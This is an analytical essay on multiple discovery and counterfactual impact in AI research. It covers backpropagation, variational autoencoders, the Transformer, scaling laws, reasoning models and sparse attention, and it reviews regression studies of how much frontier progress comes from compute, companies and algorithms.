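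Some of their own examples show that two papers can displace the same earlier paper without making the same discovery. The most cited reference in Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos is Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection currents. Another paper could replace Rayleigh's as the standard work on convection without mentioning chaos. Similarly, a 1983 paper on simulated annealing, a method of searching for good solutions to hard problems, displaced a 1953 paper on simulating the behaviour of particles. A paper that improved the particle simulations would also have displaced the 1953 paper, but with a different discovery.

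A shared reference also doesn't show that two papers were independent, since the second author may have read the first paper. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in 1953. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray evidence to build their model, so the two papers are poor evidence of what would have happened if Franklin had never worked on DNA.

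The disruption index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives the example of the J/ψ particle, which teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced on the same day in November 1974. Their papers appeared in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. A later article that cites both is therefore citing each paper along with one of its references, so it counts towards *j* instead of *i*. The papers scored −0.64 and −0.11, but would have scored 0.80 and 0.085 without the mutual citations. Li and colleagues' cut-off would exclude both papers, although they are a very clear multiple.

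Kim and colleagues instead train a model on chains of citations to learn two lists of numbers for each paper, one representing the work it builds on and the other representing the work that builds on it. If two papers have very similar second lists, later researchers have used them in much the same way. Among 332,518 physics papers, the team found 18,417 pairs that were each other's closest match and came out in the same year.

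Kim and colleagues then checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations, excluding reviews. In 34 of them, the authors acknowledged that someone else had made the same discovery independently. In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. The remaining 16 fit neither category. They count the first two groups as simultaneous discoveries, which gives a success rate of 80%. But only the first group involves a second, independent discoverer, so the rate relevant to counterfactual impact is 43%.

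If 43% of the unchecked papers were also independent multiples, independent multiples would make up about 5% of the whole physics collection. The true share is probably lower, because highly cited discoveries are more likely to have several discoverers. Still, the estimate is close to those for protein structures and evolutionary medicine, which is reassuring because the method is so different.

Every method must decide how similar two discoveries have to be to count as the same. Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics faulted Ogburn and Thomas's list for being vague about this. He therefore gives four measures of similarity for each of his pairs, including how alike the texts are and how many months apart they appeared, and lets other researchers choose their own threshold. A looser threshold produces more multiples, just as Potter's broader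 definition raised his rate from 38% to 55%.

Bikard also presents the conservation of energy as a simultaneous discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, thought that several people had instead found different pieces, which others soon assembled into the theory. If Kuhn is right, those people weren't substitutes for one another, and losing one of them might have left a gap.

Whitty thinks mathematicians can be more precise by comparing individual theorems. But two proofs of the same theorem can differ in important ways. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no general procedure can decide whether any given statement in logic is provable. Church used a notation for functions, while Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Without Turing, mathematicians would still have had the theorem from Church, but they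 might not have had the idea of the machine.

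## Near-simultaneous discoveries in AI

More than one team developed several of the main methods behind modern AI within a few years, or even a few days, of each other. Three questions help show which of these cases are evidence that someone would have developed the method anyway: whether each team got its result without learning of the other's, whether people could have used one result if the other had never existed, and how many months apart the results were.

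The time between two discoveries means little until we know whether they were made independently. Two papers can appear a week apart because both teams had heard the same rumour, while two people who find the same thing ten years apart may never have heard of each other.

### Backpropagation

To train a neural network, a program has to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. It could change the parameters one at a time and run the network again after each change. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 parameters, so every round of adjustments would have needed 18,629 extra runs. Backpropagation calculates all these effects with one run forwards and one pass backwards, which together take roughly twice as much computation as a single run.

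Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to calculate how a network's error changes with each parameter. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by a parameter of 3 to get 6, when the right answer is 5, and the error is the squared difference, 1. Working from the end, the error rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 per unit of output, and the output rises by 2 per unit of the parameter, so the error rises at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4 per unit of the parameter. In a deeper network, the program passes the error's rate per unit of output back through the earlier layers, so it calculates that rate only once.

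Seppo Linnainmaa described the method now called backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, as a way to analyse how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Hardly anyone cited the thesis before the 2010s, according to an essay on the *backstory of backpropagation*. Paul Werbos worked out the method around 1971 as a graduate student at Harvard and used it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but he didn't manage to publish it for neural networks until the early 1980s. David Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982. A forum post titled *Who invented backpropagation?* also lists related work by David Parker and Yann LeCun, both in 1985. In 1986, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method famous.

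Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation from such different problems that copying is very unlikely. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, Werbos was trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics, and Rumelhart was extending a rule for training networks with a single layer. Rumelhart later said he had known nothing of Werbos's work, and he counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries. Control engineers had also been using a closely related method since the 1950s.

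It is less clear whether one version could have replaced another. The Nobel Committee for Physics writes in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" the calculation. It gives more weight to their demonstration that a network with a hidden layer between the input and the output could learn tasks that are impossible without one, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Linnainmaa's thesis had the calculation but not the demonstration, so it could have replaced the 1986 paper only if someone had seen that the calculation could train such networks.

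The long delay before backpropagation is hard to reconcile with the view that discoveries quickly follow their prerequisites. Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676, and Frank Rosenblatt was experimenting with two-layer networks by 1962. But Rosenblatt and his contemporaries used artificial neurons that output either 0 or 1. A small change in the input of such a neuron usually has no effect on its output, so backpropagation has no usable gradient. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train two-layer networks in the 1960s, said his group would have given their eye teeth for a method like backpropagation.

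People also rejected the idea when they saw it. Werbos told Marvin Minsky that neurons with smoothly varying outputs would solve the problem, and Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced only 1s and 0s. Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work, then called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. When Rumelhart explained it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton gave him reasons why it would fail. Hinton returned to it after more than a year of trouble with a rival method. None of his students wanted to program it, so he spent a weekend doing it himself.

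Fast computers may have been a missing prerequisite. Minsky said that backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. That would help explain why most of the work on neural networks falls between 1981 and 1986. If so, losing Rumelhart might have delayed the field by about three years, until Parker and LeCun published, and a more sympathetic committee in 1972 might not have sped it up much.

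### The dispute over the 2024 Nobel Prize

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that enables machine learning with neural networks. In 1982, Hopfield published a network that stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. When the network starts from a damaged pattern, such as a misspelled word, it settles into the nearest stored one. Hinton and his colleagues developed this network into the Boltzmann machine, which learns how likely different patterns are and can generate new ones.

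Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented an influential type of recurrent network, called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a statement reproduced in a forum post by Mike Ciavarella. He accused the two men of republishing methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Shun'ichi Amari in Japan had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) reports a similar complaint on behalf of Amari and Werbos, though Wadhwa thinks that Hinton deserved recognition.

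The committee's document cites Linnainmaa and Werbos on backpropagation and a 1972 paper by Amari among the forerunners of Hopfield's network. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) had reported four years earlier that Hinton disclaimed the invention, saying that Rumelhart had come up with backpropagation independently, after others had. The dispute is mostly about whether a prize should go to the first person to have an idea or to the people who got others to use it.

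Whether Hopfield and Hinton reinvented or copied what Amari had done matters to the question of inevitability. Reinvention would be evidence that such ideas come to several people, but copying, which the word *plagiarism* suggests, would not. A missing citation can't settle which happened, because reinvention by someone who hasn't read the literature looks the same in print as copying without a citation.

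The Nobel Committee for Physics credits Geoffrey Hinton with a leading part in reviving networks with many layers in the 2000s. Many researchers had thought such networks were impractical to train. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained them one layer at a time, using a simplified Boltzmann machine. The committee adds that other methods later achieved the same performance. Since the technique was replaceable, its main effect was probably to persuade researchers to start working on such networks sooner.

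### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses each item of data into a short code and one that reconstructs the item from the code. A *variational* autoencoder gives each item a range of likely codes instead of a single one. People can then generate new items, such as images, by drawing a code at random and decoding it.

The difficulty is that training has to pass through a random draw, and backpropagation can't calculate how a random number depends on the parameters. The solution is to move the randomness elsewhere. Instead of drawing the code *z* directly from a bell curve with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, the program draws a number *ε* from a fixed bell curve and calculates

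*z* = *μ* + *σ* × *ε*

If *μ* is 3, *σ* is 2 and *ε* comes out as 0.5, then *z* is 4. Raising *μ* by 0.1 raises *z* by 0.1, and raising *σ* by 0.1 raises it by 0.05. So *z* has ordinary derivatives with respect to *μ* and *σ*, and backpropagation works again.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), from the University of Amsterdam, introduced the variational autoencoder in December 2013. A month later, *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014), from Google DeepMind in London, presented much the same method. Kingma and Welling write that the DeepMind work was "developed independently of ours", and Rezende and colleagues write that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously". These statements are better evidence than we have for most simultaneous discoveries, because a team that wanted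 all the credit would have had a reason not to make them.

Either paper could have replaced the other almost completely. Rezende and colleagues began with formulas for bell curves that Robert Price and Georges Bonnet had proved in 1958 and 1964. Those led to a rule that requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of values in the code. To reduce the computation, they changed coordinates and arrived at the same substitution as Kingma and Welling, who mention that Tim Salimans and David Knowles had used a similar one in 2013 for a different kind of model.

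Without one of the two teams, the field would have been a few weeks behind. But the formulas are half a century older than the two papers. The change by 2013 was probably that neural networks were working well and many more people were trying to combine them with probability theory, which meets Merton's condition about attention.

### The Transformer

Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published the Transformer design in June 2017. Earlier translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Each step depends on the result of the one before it, so these networks make poor use of chips that are good at doing many calculations at once.

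The Transformer uses *attention* instead. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. If a query scores 2 against one key and 0 against another, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A hundred-word sentence requires 10,000 comparisons, but the chip can do them all at once. A recurrent network needs a hundred steps in a row for the same sentence.

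Almost every part of the Transformer already existed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014. By 2017 several groups had used *self-attention*, which relates the words of a text to one another, for reading comprehension and summarising. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out that their attention formula matches an existing one except for the division by √*d*. Their new step was to remove recurrence altogether, and they knew of no earlier translation model that relied entirely on self-attention.

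Other researchers also built networks that, like the Transformer, could process a whole sentence at once. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), which appeared one month before the Transformer paper, both replaced recurrence with convolution, in which each layer combines neighbouring words. Distant words were harder to connect in these networks. The number of operations needed to link two words grew in proportion to their distance in Facebook's system and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet, but was constant in the Transformer.

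Vaswani and colleagues compared the systems by BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | English to German | English to French | Training compute for French (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | not given | not given |
| Facebook's convolutional system | 25.16 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Recurrent network with "mixture of experts" | 26.03 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
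| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The large Transformer clearly beat Facebook's system, scoring 1.3 points higher in French with less than a sixth of the compute. Its rivals were still close in quality, and anyone who wanted machine translation in 2017 could have used them. But they could not as easily have provided a design that keeps improving as people make it larger, and most of the Transformer's measured efficiency gain comes from that improvement with size.

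Some of the best evidence that the field was close to the Transformer is earlier work by the eight people who built it, so imagining the field without them also means removing some of the competing work. Noam Shazeer had led the work on the mixture-of-experts network in the table. Łukasz Kaiser had worked on the Extended Neural GPU, another convolutional alternative. Jakob Uszkoreit had co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

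The team members also seem to have needed one another. According to a note in the paper, Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer proposed several of the components. One was to run eight attention calculations side by side, because a single weighted average blurs the details. At an NVIDIA event in 2024, Llion Jones recalled that the team was removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it started to improve. Another team with the same first idea might have got a mediocre result and given up.

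Language models would probably have kept improving even if nobody had found the Transformer for a few years. In early 2018, two groups working independently of OpenAI trained recurrent networks on large amounts of ordinary text and then adapted them to other tasks. Their systems, ULMFiT and ELMo, came out a few months before OpenAI did the same with a Transformer in its first GPT model. The idea of training first on plain text therefore did not depend on the Transformer. Shazeer compared recurrent networks to steam engines and said people could have had an industrial revolution with them, but it "would just have been a pain".

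No other team is known to have built the Transformer before June 2017, and after that nobody had any reason to invent it independently. It is a singleton on the record, although it had close rivals and its parts were widely available. Without the team that built it, a delay of one to three years seems plausible, but this is a guess, and there is at least as much evidence that another Google team would have built it by the end of 2017.

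### Scaling laws and the bet on scale

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its developers add parameters, data or compute. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published detailed laws for language models. For the number of parameters *N*, when data and compute are plentiful, their law is

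*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the error in predicting the next fragment of text and *N*₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the error by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, so it falls by about 16%.

The Baidu and OpenAI papers appeared 25 months apart and don't count as a multiple. Kaplan and colleagues cite the Baidu paper, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have looked for scaling laws without it. The papers were also only partial substitutes, because only OpenAI's gave a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. That rule favoured larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which implied that companies had been building models too large for their data. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, while the DeepMind result suggested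 about twenty. Someone else would probably have found the scaling law, but OpenAI's version influenced how people designed models for two years.

Baidu had evidence first that scale helps, but OpenAI made the largest early investment in it. Its researchers had been training larger and larger text predictors since 2017, before they had the Transformer. In May 2020 they published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training it on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) took about 3 × 10^23 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

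Other companies were also building larger language models. The largest published model of the standard design had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 (OpenAI's GPT-2), about 8 billion that autumn (Nvidia), 11 billion in October (Google) and 17 billion in February 2020 (Microsoft), which is about elevenfold growth in a year. If that growth had continued without GPT-3, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, some nine months later than OpenAI did. A team led by Huawei announced a 200-billion-parameter model in April 2021, but by then GPT-3 had shown that models of that size were worth building.

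The estimate of nine months is probably too low, because the trend starts with GPT-2, and other companies may have scaled up partly to compete with OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers also expected a large enough text predictor to handle tasks that nobody had trained it for, while Google's and Microsoft's researchers mostly still adapted their models to each task. If that expectation was rare, removing the few people who held it could have delayed progress by more than we would estimate from parameter counts.

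### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI presented the first one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to think for longer and more usefully through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards a model for good results. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, with papers explaining how they had made them.

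R1 and k1.5 fail the independence test against o1. Both teams knew that OpenAI had succeeded, that it had done so with reinforcement learning, and that performance improved with more training and more thinking time. Against each other they do better. Neither team could have read the other's paper, and both found that they could leave out two complicated techniques that many researchers had guessed were behind o1, a search through branching lines of reasoning and a second model that grades each step. Rewarding correct final answers was enough. This looks like a real multiple, but one that o1 made possible. (DeepSeek had also put a preview of its model online in November 2024, so the two companies were not working in complete ignorance of each other.)

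Work from before September 2024 is better evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a version of the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, applied to a smaller model for mathematics. In August researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind showed that using more computation while answering could sometimes improve results more than using a larger model. At least two other groups were therefore close enough that a delay of several years in developing reasoning models seems unlikely. But neither had committed the resources to a full reasoning model, and o1 may be why DeepSeek later did.

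### Why fast imitation is not independent discovery

When a rival lab matches a breakthrough within four months, it shows that it can reproduce the result, but not that it would have made the discovery on its own. Suppose there are ten promising directions, each takes six months to test, and only one works. A lab that tries them one at a time in a random order needs 33 months on average to find it. A lab that has heard which one works needs six. Those six months are a good measure of the lab's engineering, but they greatly underestimate how long the discovery would have taken without the leader.

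A small hint from one lab's success can be enough for others to follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has succeeded, others realise that they can too and put serious effort into it. The clearest example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to it with RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 on a measure of how well the predicted shapes match the real ones. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but the exact architecture and training methods became public only on the day the team's own paper appeared. This suggests that many of AlphaFold 2's details were replaceable. It can't show whether anyone would have tried that general design in 2021 if DeepMind had not just won a public competition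 with it.

Ideas that spread through gossip, staff moves and papers also give rivals a head start. Epoch AI points out that they spread both ways between rich and poorer labs, since researchers move in both directions and rich labs read what poorer ones publish.

Training on another model's outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation, is the furthest thing from independent discovery. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train smaller existing models. The best of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, while one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion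 fragments of text. If the accusation is true, these companies' models resemble Claude partly because they were trained on its outputs, and the companies would have progressed more slowly without it.

These routes help explain why models that anyone can download stay close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI describes the lag as roughly constant, and in 2026 it was about four months. According to the analysis, computing power is the main factor in which labs can compete. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese lab, Zhipu, combined. In this account, training on a stronger model's outputs might let a lab match the results of several times as much compute, but probably not ten times as much, and copying methods gives poorer labs little advantage because every lab can do it.

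Four months understates the counterfactual impact of the frontier companies as a whole, because without them the developers of open models would have lost the hints, the outputs and the proof that such results were possible. It could overstate the impact of a single company. If OpenAI had never existed, the next lab to reach a given level would usually have been another frontier company, which may have been less than four months behind. Release dates add further uncertainty, since a company can finish a model long before announcing it. The Epoch analysis cites word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement, but adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before.

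### Sparse attention

In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot again published similar work at nearly the same time, this time on sparse attention and with no earlier American announcement to follow. Ordinary attention compares every fragment of a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Sparse attention reduces that work by processing only a few parts of the text in detail.

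Both companies divided the text into blocks, compared each query with a summary of every block, and applied full attention only to the blocks that matched best. In a text of 64,000 fragments divided into blocks of 64, for example, the last fragment would normally need 64,000 comparisons. With block summaries it needs 1,000, plus 1,024 more if the model then reads the best 16 blocks in full, for a total of about 3% of the original number.

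The papers came out within two days of each other, too close together for either team to have copied the other's finished system. Hints could still have passed between them earlier, and both teams drew on the same published work on choosing relevant blocks. Either method could replace the other in most uses. DeepSeek's method also keeps a compressed view of the whole text and a window of recent fragments, and its developers trained a model with it from the start. Moonshot's method is simpler and can switch back to full attention, which made it easier to add to an existing model.

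### The cases that pass the tests

| Case | Independent? | Could one have replaced the other? | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, Werbos and Rumelhart | Yes | The calculation, yes; the demonstration, only partly | About 130 |
| Variational autoencoders | Yes | Almost completely | 1 |
| The Transformer and Facebook's convolutional system | Yes | For translation in 2017, mostly; for later language models, doubtful | 1 |
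| Scaling laws, Baidu and OpenAI | No | Partly | 25 |
| Reasoning models, o1 and R1 | No | Mostly | 4 |
| Reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5 | Of each other, probably; of o1, no | Mostly | Same day |
| Sparse attention | Probably | Mostly | Less than 1 |

Backpropagation, variational autoencoders and sparse attention are the strongest multiples here. Like the older catalogues, they can't show how common multiples are, but it may be informative that in each case a number of people already knew what the problem was. Researchers in the 1960s wanted to train hidden layers, researchers in 2013 wanted to combine neural networks with random variables, and by 2025 companies with chatbots wanted to process long texts more cheaply.

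The bet on scale and the first reasoning model were different, because part of the achievement was deciding to spend a great deal of money on an unproven direction. That decision is also the part that rivals can copy most easily once they have seen it work. Both cases fail the independence test, but others might still have made the same decisions. The trend in model sizes before GPT-3 and the work on reasoning before o1 suggest that they would have done so months or perhaps a year or two later, though this is much weaker evidence than two finished results from teams that had not heard of each other.

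It is also becoming harder to check whether discoveries were independent. In 2013 two teams could publish their methods in full and say in print that neither had known of the other's work. Companies now keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders see release dates but have to guess how the work was done and whether it was independent. If Anthropic really did reproduce o1's method in two weeks, it would be most useful to know how far its researchers had got before the announcement.

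## How much of frontier progress comes from computing power, shared ideas and individual companies

Even without knowing a company's methods, outsiders can compare many models to estimate how much of a model's performance is associated with its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It concludes that progress at the frontier came mostly from compute, while better methods mattered more for small models.

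They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in many academic subjects, adjusted for guessing. They then ran a regression, a calculation that finds which combination of factors best predicts the scores:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.1 for 75% and 2.2 for 90%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect measures the improvement that all developers' models share at a given level of compute. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute and date. The remainder is the part of each model's result that compute, period and developer don't explain.

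Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period effect for models released from mid-2024 to early 2025 is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same score. In the regression, this shared progress was already equivalent to 7.8 times as much compute for models released between late 2023 and mid-2024, and it did not increase after that.

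### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to compute. The share is 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period. These percentages depend on the starting amount of compute, so the change from one model to the other is easier to interpret. The table shows that change and also compares the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest later model to do so.

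| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (operations) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

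Compute at the frontier rose about 5,000-fold and accounts for more than all of the improvement. The figure for the individual model is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

It may also mean that the compute figure is wrong. OpenAI has not published one, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution from compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and more than half of the unexplained shortfall disappears.

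Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from this source. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. (Their table gives the total rise as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.) This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the 10^25.8 operations they assign to DeepSeek-V3 can't be right. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. To do 10^25.8 operations in that time, each chip would have needed to do about 6 × 10^15 per second, roughly three times the maximum for that type of chip.

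The likely explanation is that the estimate counts all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. The model has a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the network, about 37 billion parameters, for each fragment of text. Correcting for this cuts the model's estimated compute about 18-fold and lowers compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5. The 0.5 isn't a new estimate, because correcting every such model would also change the 0.79, but the check supports the main result much less than it appears to.

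The effect of compute also seems to be weaker for large models. Among the larger half of the major companies' models, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5 difference in log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

Compute is still important, since even a 500-fold increase is far larger than a shared gain of 7.5-fold. But the data don't support a figure as precise as 88%. Companies with good researchers also find it easier to raise money for chips, so some of the progress attributed to compute in the regression may have depended on those researchers.

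The figure is also becoming outdated. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included the models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the compute.

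### Company effects

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest developer effects, equivalent to using about 61 times as much compute as small developers. Neither company had the best model in any period. DeepSeek's effect is equivalent to only 2.3 times as much, although overestimates of its compute, like the one above, would make it look less efficient than it is.

Both leaders specialised in small models that learned from larger ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the table, by cutting down one of its own larger models and training what was left to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 operations seem to cover only the imitation training. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text that other models had written. Ho notes that researchers usually count only the compute for the small model, so a company whose small model learns from a larger one appears to have found a much better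 method. Mertens and colleagues list such teacher models among the possible ingredients of a company's "secret sauce", but this means that part of the 61-fold advantage comes from compute that someone spent on another model.

The regression gives only imprecise estimates for the companies that matter most at the frontier. Its coefficients imply factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but none is statistically significant. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 550. The three estimates are close together, as expected if these companies could replace one another, but they are so uncertain that the true factors could still differ greatly.

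### Differences between one company's models

Models from the same company also vary a lot. After accounting for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as a model at the 10th percentile that used 41 times more compute. On MMLU-Pro, that is roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. Across all 809 models, 47% of the variation in performance is unexplained, while 32% is associated with compute and 14–18% with the company.

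One would look for the influence of skilled individuals in the differences between teams at the same company. If a strong team can get 41 times as much out of its chips as a weak one there, then who works on a model matters a great deal, even if the company does not.

But the unexplained part also contains everything else the regression left out. A model specialised for programming, for example, will do worse on a general test. Errors in estimating compute also add to the unexplained part, and on a logarithmic scale an 18-fold error is more than three-quarters of the 41-fold spread. On a test of competition mathematics, the spread grows to 186-fold, probably because some developers concentrated on mathematics and others did not. To separate skill from these explanations, someone would have to follow teams from one model to the next and see whether the same people keep doing better than predicted,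 but Mertens and colleagues' data don't record who built each model.

### Two ideas that gain value with scale

A different approach is to measure what each method contributes. In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had produced that gain.

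They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain *f*, meaning that the new method needs only *C*/*f* where the old one needs compute *C*. To find *f*, they removed one component at a time from a small modern model (an ablation) and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but because the improvements overlap, all the components together were only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design they started from. Even with generous allowances for methods they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

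Their explanation for the rest is that *f* can depend on *C*. The older design was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers and forgets. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted a curve to each. Above a minimum error that no model can get below, the error fell in proportion to

- *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM
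- *C*^(−0.093) for the Transformer

When a Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match the improvement, so the gap widens as compute grows. In the experiments, the Transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high error to 29 times at a lower one. If the curves continue to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the advantage would be 352 times.

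The second change that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rebalancing, the switch from OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data to the rule DeepMind found in 2022 and used for its Chinchilla model. The two rules give similar results for small models, but as models grow, OpenAI's rule gives them less and less data for their size. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch is worth a factor of only 1.1 at 10^18 operations and 1.2 at 10^20. The factor rises to 3.7 at the 2023 level and would exceed 40 at 10^25 if anyone still followed the old rule.

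Everything else Gundlach and colleagues included multiplies the gain by 2.6, to a total of 3,360. Because gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and by that measure the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing make up 88% of the total. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, from methods they left out or from errors in either estimate.

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips, so the curves have to be extrapolated over roughly another five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the same two changes still account for most of it. An earlier version of the analysis gave a total of 6,930, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The comparison may also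 be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how best to scale up Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

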